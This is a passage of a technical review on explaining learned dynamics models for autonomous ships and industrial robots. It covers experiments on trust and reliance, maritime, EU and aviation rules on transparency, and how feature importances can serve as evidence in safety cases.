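Researchers usually measure trust, which is an attitude, with a questionnaire. They measure reliance, which is a behaviour, by recording whether people follow a system's advice. Reliance is appropriate if people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, so an experiment has to include some wrong advice and report how often people accepted each kind.

Suppose a system gives right advice 90 times out of 100, and an officer accepts 80 per cent of both the right and the wrong advice. The officer makes the right choice 74 times, by accepting 72 right recommendations and rejecting 2 wrong ones. If an explanation makes the officer more trusting and raises acceptance of both to 95 per cent, the officer makes the right choice 86 times. But the officer also follows an average of 9.5 of the 10 wrong recommendations instead of 8, so the explanation has made the ship less safe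 if wrong advice leads to collisions.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, measured both trust and reliance in two experiments with 72 and 56 psychology students. The correlation between students' trust and how often they followed the advice was 0.45 in the first experiment, and 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups of the second. Differences in trust therefore accounted for 20 to 45 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant correlation between trust and reliance across studies. A trust questionnaire alone is therefore weak evidence of what people will do.

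### When the advice is wrong

Each student in these experiments steered a ship on a screen while another ship approached. Sixteen seconds into each of 40 scenarios, a decision aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The student then had eight seconds to pause the scenario and choose a manoeuvre. The instructions explained that Caskade takes into account the distance between the ships, the length of the detour and the collision regulations, which usually favour turning right and passing behind the other ship.

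In the first experiment, Caskade gave wrong advice in four of the 32 scenarios that required a turn. In the second, it gave wrong advice in eight of the 32, and half the students also saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation.

| Experiment | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| First | 72% | 68% |
| Second, without confidence ratings | 74.5% | 51.3% |
| Second, with confidence ratings | 76.2% | 60.6% |

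In the first experiment, students accepted wrong advice almost as often as right advice, even though they knew which factors Caskade considered. Students who saw the confidence ratings accepted more of the wrong advice than those who did not, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

One reason may be that the ratings varied too little. On the easiest problems, Caskade was always right and displayed a confidence of 75 to 80 per cent. On the hardest, it was right in only 7 of 12 cases but still displayed 65 to 69 per cent. Students therefore had only a difference of about ten points to help them distinguish perfect advice from advice little better than a coin toss. Ratings that matched Caskade's accuracy might have worked better.

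The students also rejected too much good advice. In the second experiment, they made the right choice in about 68 per cent of the turning scenarios, whereas always following Caskade would have been right in 75 per cent. But at sea, following one piece of wrong advice could do far more harm than several unnecessary interventions.

Pharmer and colleagues argue that explaining Caskade's factors in advance improved reliance compared with an earlier study. Acceptance of turn advice rose from 66 to 72 per cent, while acceptance of wrong advice fell from 85 to 68 per cent. But the earlier version of Caskade did not account for the collision regulations, so both the aid and the instructions changed between the studies. The main gain was supposedly in left-turn advice, which students accepted 61 per cent of the time. The paper gives the earlier study's figure as 48 per cent in one place and 63 per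 cent in another, and if 63 per cent is correct, acceptance of left-turn advice did not improve.

In the second experiment, students who followed wrong advice passed the other ship at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels, while those who rejected it passed at about 21, so following the advice was safer by this measure. The paper does not explain this result. Caskade's advice may have been wrong because of the detour or the regulations, or the table's labels may be reversed. The acceptance rates therefore measure how often students followed advice that the researchers had classed as wrong, but not whether rejecting it would have prevented a collision.

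### What experienced navigators gain

Professional navigators may use explanations better than students do. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. The display had four levels of transparency, which showed different amounts of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes the preparation for this experiment, which included observing and interviewing 11 navigators and developing the display in workshops with five.

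More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next) without increasing their mental workload. It also helped them understand the system's reasoning in both heavy and light traffic. But navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display showed its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution about using such displays when time is short.

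This is good evidence that professionals can learn something useful from a system's reasoning. But the navigators were asked to interpret the display, so the results do not show whether they would have stopped a dangerous manoeuvre. An earlier review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), covers 17 controlled experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. According to Ranjan and colleagues, it found benefits for both situation awareness and performance, without extra workload.

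In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tested contrastive explanations, which give the reason a system chose one manoeuvre over another. Their planner simulates many routes and adds up several penalties for each, such as those for collision risk and departure from the planned course. The explanation gives the penalty on which the chosen route beats the alternative by the most, in terms a navigator uses, such as the closest distance to the other ship.

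For example, suppose the chosen route scores 2 for collision risk and 5 for departure from the planned course, while the original route scores 20 and 0. The planner selects the route with the lower total, 7 rather than 20, and explains its choice by the lower collision risk. The explanation omits the 5 points for leaving the planned course because it includes only the criteria on which the chosen route is better. An officer who hears only arguments in favour of a manoeuvre may accept it too readily.

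Contrastive explanations still have an advantage over importances because they compare two complete simulated manoeuvres, which directly shows what the model predicts would happen if the ship acted differently. Jose and colleagues used a simple model of an eight-metre boat, but a learned dynamics model could produce the same kind of forecast.

Four experienced officers each watched videos of four encounters, and together they accepted 12 of the 16 proposed manoeuvres. Three of the four refusals came in the same encounter, with two ships approaching head-on. The officers who refused wanted to talk to the other ships and choose a different manoeuvre. The officers generally found the explanations useful, but their ratings suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One ignored the explanation in a simple encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought explanations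 could shorten reaction times in complex traffic.

The study did not score decisions as right or wrong, and it had no comparison group without explanations. With only four participants, it is best read as design advice. For example, three of the four wanted to choose the alternative manoeuvre themselves.

### Importance scores that no model produced

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to testing an importance chart, a survey completed by 66 people. About half were captains or officers of the watch. They looked at pictures of two ship encounters and described what they would do, then saw the same pictures with an assistant's decision and importance scores for speed and rudder.

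Most participants found the output easy to understand. Their average agreement that they had difficulty with it was 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the researchers had drawn the scores themselves to match the correct decision, without using a model, so these answers show that the picture was clear but not that it taught participants how a model works.

Participants tended to disagree that the assistant had changed what they intended to do. That was reasonable, because most had already assessed the situation correctly and the assistant was never wrong. Since the assistant made no errors, the survey could not test whether importance scores help people catch them. It also measured trust only after participants had seen the scores, so it can't show whether the scores changed their trust. A simple follow-up could give some participants scores that contradict the situation and count how many notice.

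The participants worried that junior officers would rely too much on the advice and stop judging traffic for themselves, and that faulty sensors or false GPS signals would make the advice wrong.

Research on self-driving cars shows the same gap between attitudes and decisions. Ranjan and colleagues reviewed 25 studies, and the driving experiments had a median of 40 participants. Explanations generally increased trust, though not always significantly, and significantly improved understanding in every study that measured it. The review found a notable lack of evidence that explanations build trust in autonomous vessels in practice.

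Developers sometimes claim more than they have tested. A 2025 press release from Osaka Metropolitan University is titled *Explainable AI for ship navigation raises trust, decreases human error*, but its text offers only a researcher's expectation that the system can earn maritime workers' trust. The underlying research paper, *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance* (2024), bases its claim of effectiveness on a numerical experiment.

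### How much time is there?

Two ships three nautical miles apart, approaching head-on at 8 metres per second each, will meet in just under six minutes. An officer must decide sooner than that because a large ship is slow to turn, but still has time to read a short explanation. A robot arm moving at one metre per second reaches a person half a metre away in half a second. Nobody can read an explanation and act on it in that time, so the robot needs an automatic stop.

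The length of the forecast also limits how long an operator has to understand an explanation. ReLiNet's ship forecasts cover one minute. If an officer takes 20 seconds to understand an explanation, a third of the forecast is in the past. In that time, a controller that replans every second has made 20 new forecasts, each with its own importances. The robot forecasts cover only six seconds, and a controller that replans at every step makes ten of them per second.

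Jose and colleagues gain time by explaining manoeuvres before they begin. Their program simulates the encounter in five-second steps until the planner first changes course or speed, then displays the explanation for that future decision. This works as long as the other ships behave as predicted. In the study, they all moved in straight lines and the system had their exact positions.

An importance chart may not help an operator notice an error, even if the operator has enough time to study it. The operator needs a signal that looks different when the forecast is wrong, but ReLiNet's contributions add up to its prediction whether or not the forecast is right. A growing gap between the predicted and measured rate of turn would be a more direct warning. It would also help operators decide when to step in, which Veitch and Alsos count among operators' needs.

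### Different displays for different users

Developers have more time than operators and want more detail. In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021) therefore designed two displays of feature importances for a simulated docking vessel, one for developers and one for seafarers or operators. They considered each group's background knowledge, how much risk it associates with the system's predictions, and how quickly it has to evaluate them. These differences affect whether a display should show every importance or only the main ones, whether it has to work in real time, and what form it should take.

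The designs follow sensibly from these differences, but the paper does not list a user test among its contributions. For a model like ReLiNet, the same approach might show developers each importance and torque separately, and show operators the predicted path with one short reason.

Another option is to let users ask for the explanation they want. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Yin, Lam and Watson, 2026) describes a framework that approximates a controller with if-then rules and importance scores, which a language model turns into a written report. Users can ask about one situation, a group of similar situations or the controller's general behaviour.

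Yin and colleagues describe "simulated user experiments" that involved no human users. In the first example, they imagine an engineer who wants to understand a controller that balances a pole on a cart, and work through the questions this engineer might ask. They also tested whether five small language models could identify which kind of explanation a user wanted. The models classified 94.5 to 100 per cent of 1,000 generated requests correctly. This shows that the software can sort requests, but the experiments did not test whether its reports help people make better decisions.

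One of the printed reports shows why a test with people matters. When the pole is hardly moving and leans in the positive direction, the rules give a positive force, but the language model's report states that the controller pushes left. If positive means right, as it usually does, the report has the direction backwards. This may only be loose wording, but an engineer who read the report without the rules could misunderstand the controller.

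### Testing explanations on assessors

Assessors and accident investigators can spend days on a single forecast. They can rerun the model, change its inputs and compare the results with recorded motion, so importances are probably more useful to them than to an operator on watch. A reviewer can find faults this way, such as the newsgroup program's reliance on the word "Posting". But more time does not prevent false reassurance, and none of these experiments tested assessors.

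Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give assessors several ship models, some sound and some with planted faults, such as a rudder that turns the ship the wrong way in heavy seas. Half the assessors would get only the models' test results, and the other half would also get the importances. The researchers would then compare how many faults each group found, how many sound models it rejected and how long it took.

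The planted faults should include some that importances cannot reveal, such as a stuck sensor that affects ReLiNet's forecast only through the initial window of measurements. If assessors who see the importances miss more of these faults than assessors who don't, the explanations are giving false reassurance.

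## What do regulators and standards ask for?

The rules that apply to a machine largely determine what an assessor has to examine. The rules for autonomous ships, industrial robots and aircraft mention explanation or transparency, but mostly to mean that people should understand a system well enough to use and supervise it. For evidence of safety, they rely on tests, risk assessments and limits on where the machine may operate.

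Regulations, codes and standards differ in legal force. An EU regulation binds manufacturers directly, while a non-mandatory code becomes binding only if a government decides to apply it. A standard or recommended practice is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but following one is often the easiest way to convince an authority.

### The international code for autonomous ships

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. It covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, even if they have a crew on board. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. Each flag state, the country where a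 ship is registered, decides whether to apply it.

A mandatory version of the code is due to be adopted on 1 July 2030 and to enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* records that several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. In the meantime, governments are supposed to report their experience with the voluntary version. The committee ran out of time in May to design this reporting phase and also postponed a proposal on the interaction between people and automation.

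The Code's section on explainability is two sentences long. The first states that software "should be transparent and explainable at all stages of its operational life", including all its decision-making. The second states that the purpose is for the relevant personnel to understand the technology, its development and its operation. It mentions auditable methods, data sources and documentation as ways to achieve this. "Explainable" is not among the 44 terms the Code defines. A developer could plausibly satisfy this section with good records of the training data, training method and tests, without calculating any importances.

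Other sections cover the crew and remote operators, who should be able to interpret the system's outputs, check its decisions and override it. The software should also give them timely indications of how accurate its output is. The gap between the predicted and measured rate of turn would be one such indication.

The Code's navigation rules apply to learned dynamics models. An autonomous navigation system should predict how the ship's situation will develop, make its analysis accessible and keep its manoeuvres within safe operating limits. The Code sets no accuracy threshold for these predictions, so the company seeking approval agrees on evaluation criteria with the flag state. The general aim is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. For example, if a planner needs position forecasts accurate to 10 metres over one minute, the company could put that limit in its test plan and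 check it in sea trials.

The Code is more specific about the tests themselves:

- Simulation can be part of the evidence, but it "should not replace full-scale testing". The results of Baier and colleagues on a simulated patrol ship would therefore not be enough for approval.
- The test plan should consider incorrect and unexpected inputs, including their order and timing. The false-reading test for latches described earlier would fit here.
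- Protection against failures should consist mainly of independent layers. An emergency manoeuvre planned with the same learned model would not be independent of that model's errors.

Flag states can issue a provisional certificate that lets a ship operate during testing, for a limited time and in a limited area. A developer could use this period to collect the 99 supervised runs needed for the 95 per cent error bound described earlier. The bound would apply only to the kinds of weather and traffic encountered during the trials.

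Each autonomous system should also have an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it can work as intended, and be able to detect whether it is inside that range. The Code's examples include geographical boundaries, maximum wind speed and wave height. These limits are not enough for a learned model, because a ship in light wind can still make a manoeuvre unlike anything in the training data. The developer would also need to include the range of manoeuvres in the domain and monitor it.

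Finally, the ship should log enough data to restore a complete record of its operations, including automated decisions where applicable, and keep that data for at least 30 days. Each second, the log for ReLiNet would gain 11 new measurements and commands, plus the 240 planned inputs behind the chosen forecast. At four bytes per number, that is about 2.6 gigabytes in 30 days. After an accident, an investigator could use this log and the exact version of the model to recalculate every importance or rerun the forecast with changed inputs.

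### Guidance from class societies

Class societies set technical rules for ships and check that ships meet them, and flag states often authorise these societies to survey ships and issue certificates. Their guidance can therefore influence an approval even when it is voluntary. DNV, one of the largest class societies, has published separate recommended practices for different kinds of model.

DNV's practice *Assurance of simulation models* (2021) covers models based on first principles, such as equations of motion. Its *Data-driven applications* covers models built from data, with an update planned for early 2024. *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671, 2023), the broadest of the three, sets out a framework for increasing confidence that an AI-enabled system meets expectations. One part of a hybrid ship model fits the first practice and another fits the other two, so the developer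 would have to assure the parts separately and then show that they work together.

The 2023 practice treats explanation as a matter of ethics. A passage reproduced in Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI* lists "explicability" as one of five core ethical principles, along with beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The principle gives developers a reason to explain a model but doesn't tell them how.

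Its approach to evidence is more practical. As DNV's *AssuranceOps* describes it, the developer makes a claim about the system, collects evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim. The examples of evidence are test results, simulation scenarios, robustness checks, monitoring logs and risk analysis. Importances could be added if they supported a specific claim, such as that a model does not use a certain sensor. The developer would then have to show that importances can support that claim. ReLiNet's importances could not support it for a sensor that affects the forecast only through the initial window.

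How much evidence a model needs depends on what could go wrong. In a presentation on model assurance, DNV ties the required level of confidence to the risk that the model is "fooling the user". ABS (2024), an American class society, matches the checks for a simulation model or digital twin to how critical it is. A model that suggests fuel-saving speeds to a captain would therefore need less evidence than one that steers the same ship into harbour.

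DNV's *Building Confidence in Model-Based Predictions* says it is essential to combine physical and data-driven models and to quantify their uncertainty. Quantifying uncertainty is the safer recommendation, because a hybrid with badly wrong physics can do worse than a neural network alone, as in the underwater-vehicle simulations described earlier.

### EU law on robots and other machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It is binding law and covers industrial robots. Its strictest procedure applies to systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. To certify a product in this category, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.

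A safety function is a protective measure whose failure could increase a risk. If a robot arm uses a learned model only to plan faster movements, and a separate conventional controller stops the arm when anyone comes too close, the model performs no safety function. If the model calculates how close a person may come before the arm has to brake, it is part of the safety function.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear, since the Regulation does not define it. A network that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies. A manufacturer could argue that a network with fixed parameters does not, because its behaviour stopped evolving when training ended. But the notified body might reply that machine learning still produced that behaviour, and that nobody can review it like ordinary code.

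The Regulation has one requirement that resembles a duty to explain. Where relevant, machinery with self-evolving behaviour must communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, including what it will do and why. The requirement is among the rules on ergonomics and concerns the machine's actions. A robot could meet it with a message that it is slowing down because someone has entered the cell.

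The other requirements concern behaviour and records. A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Software that performs safety functions must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure they remain available for a year. For machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the technical documentation must also, where appropriate, describe the system's capabilities, limitations, data, development and testing. A learned dynamics model's error at each step of the prediction horizon would belong in this documentation, along with the loads and speeds in its training data.

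### How the AI Act applies to machinery

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring explanations of individual outputs. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret their output. The instructions must describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable", so a provider may not have to build such features. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, in areas such as employment and credit, but this right does not cover a model's forecast of a robot's joint angles.

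In 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's requirements and changed how it applies to machinery. The amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act
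- 2 August 2028 for systems in products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that AI safety components in machinery would otherwise have had to meet both the Act's high-risk requirements and the Machinery Regulation. Only certain provisions of the Act apply directly to Section B products, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes, and lawmakers are to implement the high-risk requirements separately. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also says the move reduces the number of obligations under the Act.

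The postponed 2028 date applies to Section A, which no longer includes machinery, so a robot manufacturer should look first to the Machinery Regulation and any later rules made under it. Some summaries can be misleading on this point, such as the National Law Review's, which names machinery among the products affected by the postponement.

Section B already contained the EU's laws on marine equipment and civil aviation. For the machines discussed here, each sector's own rules now largely determine what developers have to show. Article 13 may still influence those rules, but it does not directly require a robot's safety component to explain its output.

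### Standards for robots and functional safety

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition has one part for the robot and another for the complete application, including the cell and its safeguards. Following ISO 10218 is voluntary, but if the European Commission officially lists a standard under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer that follows that standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

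The standard covers functions such as emergency stops, speed monitoring and protection of people near the arm. An assessor can test these functions by triggering them and measuring the arm's response. If the arm takes too long to stop, explaining its motion forecast does not make it safer.

Robot safety functions also have to be very reliable. A common requirement, performance level d, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. This limit covers random hardware faults, and a wrong forecast is a different kind of failure. But to show similar reliability for a learned model by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about three million hours without a dangerous error. That is roughly 340 years of continuous operation, compared with the 73 minutes in the KUKA arm's dataset.

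Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes three ways to use AI in functional safety. Developers can put AI inside a safety function, use a conventional safety function to protect people from equipment that AI controls, or use AI to design a safety function. For robots with learned dynamics models, the second is usually the easiest to justify, because the model's mistakes won't endanger anyone as long as the conventional system stops the robot in time.

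This solution is harder to apply to ships. A robot arm can usually stop and stay still, whereas a large ship needs a long distance to stop and may drift onto rocks afterwards. The backup system would often need its own forecast, perhaps from a simpler physical model with a generous safety margin.

TR 5469 includes transparency and explainability among the properties of AI that affect risk. Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* points out that, as a technical report, TR 5469 offers guidance and not mandatory requirements. A successor, TS 22440, is in development. According to ISO/IEC, it covers the same three uses and applies to all types of AI technology unless it states otherwise. Its first part is to contain requirements. ISO/IEC's listing for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that the third part, which contains examples, was still a draft when its comment period closed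 on 11 April 2026. Until ISO and IEC publish the series, an assessor can use the drafts as a source of questions but cannot certify a product against them.

### Aviation has more detailed objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has said more than the maritime and machinery authorities about what an explanation should do. Its guidance has separate chapters on AI explainability and on learning assurance, which extends the checks on ordinary software to training data and the training process.

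The 2024 edition of this guidance, Issue 02 of the agency's Concept Paper, distinguishes between two groups who need explanations. Engineers, certification staff and accident investigators need them during development and after flights, while pilots and other users need them during operation. An applicant should identify who needs an explanation and why, and choose and document suitable methods. For users, the applicant also has to decide how detailed an explanation should be and when to show it, considering how much time users have.

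Explainability in the guidance also includes some functions that would not normally count as explanations. The system should monitor whether its inputs are within the conditions it was designed for and indicate how confident it is in its output.

EASA's proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI are not yet binding. EASA published the proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), and describes it as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would connect the general specifications to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the requirements would depend on how much authority a system has and how it affects safety.

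EASA also opened a ten-week consultation on Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems with more autonomy. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still called this issue "proposed".

A joint committee of two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, called both ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE held a public consultation on a draft in August and September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from that August gave June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), while EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The standard will be voluntary, but aviation authorities can accept such standards as a way to meet their rules.

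### No requirement for importances, and little on how to test them

The MASS Code, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act do not require feature importances. EASA's guidance lets applicants choose their methods, so feature importances are one option among several. The MASS Code is "technology neutral" by its own description and does not rule out the plain neural networks that Baier, Boukhers and Staab expected certification bodies to refuse. An interpretable model may still make approval easier, but a developer can also seek approval for an ordinary LSTM supported by strong test results, tight operating limits and an independent backup.

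EASA's guidance comes closest to requiring a test of explanations. Applicants should ensure that the explanation is valid for each output relevant to the user's task, but the guidance does not prescribe a test or a passing score. Under the MASS Code, operators should be able to check the accuracy of the system's output, which tests the forecast rather than its explanation.

There are good reasons not to prescribe a method, since the best test depends on what the explanation is for and a method written into law could be out of date within a few years. But without a prescribed method, developers can choose whichever test their explanation passes. For example, a developer could present ReLiNet's infidelity of 0.0 as validation, although it comes from an adding-up test and not a change test.

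A regulator could close this gap by requiring developers to state what each explanation is supposed to show, describe a result that would prove it wrong, and report how often that result occurred in tests. The regulator would not have to choose a method.

### When a changed model needs a new review

Developers often retrain a model when they get more data, and every regime has some procedure for changes. The table shows the main triggers for these procedures in the binding rules and the MASS Code.

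| Rules | What leads to a new review |
|---|---|
| MASS Code | Any software change calls for a fresh look at the ship's concept of operations. Major modifications also call for an additional survey. |
| Machinery Regulation | If a notified body has certified the type, it must approve changes that may affect compliance. |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count. |
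| EU aviation rules | Changes to an approved aircraft design need approval, with more scrutiny for those that affect safety more. |

The MASS Code for autonomous ships includes, among its examples of major modifications, software updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of a system. Stability here probably means that the software runs reliably, not that a model's state shrinks towards zero. Retraining a dynamics model could count as such an update even if the program code stays the same, because new parameters can change every forecast. The flag state has some discretion over how much of the risk assessment the company has to repeat.

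New training data can weaken the case for an existing approval even before anyone retrains the model. For example, if a developer discovers that a roll sensor was stuck during a tenth of the training voyages, the evidence for the model on board is weaker, although the model itself has not changed. The developer should check the affected forecasts even if the rules do not call for a formal review.

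DNV warned in 2023 that each new data point could invalidate a conventional certificate, which normally lasts three to five years. It therefore recommends real-time monitoring and regular updates to the evidence. Hafver (2025), in a presentation on the 2023 practice, also lists continuous or frequent updating as the way to handle systems that change. DNV's warning is too strong for a model with fixed parameters, but even that model can become outdated as the machine changes.

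All these procedures could easily miss a change in the explanation. A reviewer who compares only the old and new forecasts could find nothing wrong, even if the new importances no longer support a claim the developer based on the old ones. Developers who use importances as evidence should therefore retest them after each retraining.

### Approvals on the public record

It is hard to tell from public documents whether any authority has approved a ship or industrial robot that relies on a learned dynamics model. A certificate may not mention the model. The MASS Code's certificate comes with a record of the ship's key systems, modes of operation, limitations and fallback plans, but the form has no separate entry for the type of motion model or its prediction error. The certificate of a ship that uses an LSTM might therefore mention only an "autonomous navigation system".

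IMO's list of committee papers shows that autonomous ships are operating. Japan reported on trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres, and Russia reported on its experience with autonomous ships under its flag. The entries do not describe how these ships predict their motion, so they are not evidence that a learned dynamics model has been approved.

Public information about robots is also limited, because manufacturers do not have to publish the technical documentation they prepare for authorities and notified bodies. Even a published certificate for a robot that uses machine learning would not show that the approval relied on a learned dynamics model. The network might only recognise objects in camera images, or the assessor might have approved a conventional safety controller without examining the learned model. To show that the approval relied on a learned dynamics model,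 a manufacturer would have to publish what the model does in the safety function and which tests of its forecasts the assessor accepted.

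## What can stated importances support in a safety case?

Even where no rule requires importances, a developer may want to use them as evidence, usually in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the ferry stays at least 5 metres from the quay wall". Evidence is something an assessor can inspect, such as trial results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by breaking the claim into smaller ones until each can be tested.

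An assessor can question the context, evidence or inference of such an argument, according to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023). Suppose a developer cites the zero importance of past wind readings to argue that a ship model ignores them. The context is wrong if the importances came from an older version of the model. The evidence is wrong if the software miscalculated them. Even if both are right, the inference fails if the readings affect the forecast in a way the importances leave out, as they can in ReLiNet.

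### How AMLAS builds the argument

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out the University of York's method for building a safety case for a learned component. It has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Developers start from the hazards of the whole system and work out which safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
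2. **Requirements.** They turn these into measurable limits on the model's performance and robustness.
3. **Data.** They collect data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and set some aside for verification.
4. **Learning.** They train candidate models, choose one and record their reasons.
5. **Verification.** Testers who are independent of the developers check the model on data the developers have not seen.
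6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the machine, test the two together and monitor them in use.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a self-driving car. The car's camera system must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the video frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the planned path. False detections must occur in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and the system must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The second stage turns these requirements into a single score for finding and locating signs, which must be at least 0.90. The developer must then show that a model with this score meets all three requirements. An NRMSE limit for a dynamics model would need the same justification, because a model can have a good average score and still forecast the one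 quantity that matters poorly.

The example also shows how demanding the data stage can be. Paterson and colleagues list six conditions, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign, with three or four levels each. They ask for samples of every viable combination, out of 1,728 in total.

AMLAS focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. A dynamics model trained on old records fits, since the next recorded state is the known answer. But most of the examples in the guidance are classifiers, so a ship developer has to adapt them.

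Explanations are optional in AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues call interpretability a "soft constraint" that may be crucial to whether people accept a system. Developers can make it a safety requirement in the second stage, but only if they link it clearly to a safety outcome. In the verification stage, experts may then have to evaluate the explanations. In the guidance's example, a system produces a map of the retina before diagnosing eye disease, and testers could show clinical staff the map without the diagnosis to check that the map is clear enough.

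A similar test would work for a ship model. Testers could give engineers the importances for a forecast, ask how the forecast would change with five more degrees of rudder, and then rerun the model to check their answer. The engineers would get the answer wrong if they misread the importances or if the importances themselves were misleading.

### From a hazard to a limit on prediction error

A team could use a hazard and operability study to find the hazards of a harbour ferry whose model-predictive controller uses a learned model. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues do this for an underwater vehicle. The team applies guide words such as "too much", "too little" and "no" to each signal in the system. Applying "too little" to the predicted radius of a turn reveals a serious hazard, in which the controller plans a tighter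 turn than the ferry can make and so starts turning too late.

Suppose the ferry approaches a quay wall at 4 metres per second and must turn 90 degrees to run parallel to it. At full rudder its turning circle has a radius of 50 metres, but the model predicts 40. To save time, the controller turns as late as it can while planning to stay 15 metres from the wall, so it starts the turn 55 metres away. The turn actually takes 50 metres, which leaves 5. If the ferry is 2 metres closer to the wall than its position sensor indicates, and an unexpected current pushes it 3 metres closer still, it touches the wall. Replanning every second doesn't help, because the rudder is already at its limit.

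We can now work backwards to a requirement. If the ferry must always stay 5 metres from the wall and the controller plans for 15, there are 10 metres to spare. The sensor and the current can use up 5 of them, so the model may use the other 5. A quarter of a circle with a radius of 50 metres is about 79 metres long and takes the ferry 20 seconds, so the requirement has to cover a 20-second horizon:

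*In at least 999 of 1,000 approaches within the operating envelope, no forecast of up to 20 seconds may overestimate the distance to the wall by more than 5 metres.*

The envelope might allow speeds up to 4 metres per second, winds up to 10 metres per second, any load up to the permitted maximum, and water at least 6 metres deep. Depth matters because ships turn more widely in shallow water. The requirement limits only overestimates because a model that predicts too wide a turn makes the ferry turn early. If boats are moored on the inside of the turn, the developer needs a second limit for that error.

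Testers can check this requirement without importances. But the developer might also want to make claims about how the model makes its forecasts, and importances look like natural evidence for those claims.

### Does the model use a signal it shouldn't?

Suppose the ferry's records include presses of a button that captains use just before they turn. A model trained on these records could learn to predict turns from the button, which nobody presses when the ferry steers itself. If the button's stated importance is large, the developer has found a leak and should fix it.

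A small importance is much weaker evidence against a leak than a large one is for it. Leaked information can also be hidden in a legitimate input. For example, the filter applied to the KUKA robot data mixed later measurements into earlier ones, and a joint angle's importance cannot show how much of the angle's value comes from those later measurements. The direct check is to prepare the test data again using only past measurements and see whether the prediction error rises.

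To test the claim that the model ignores a separate signal like the button, the developer can replace the signal's values with those from another voyage and rerun the model. A single changed forecast disproves the claim, but it has good support if thousands of realistic substitutions change nothing.

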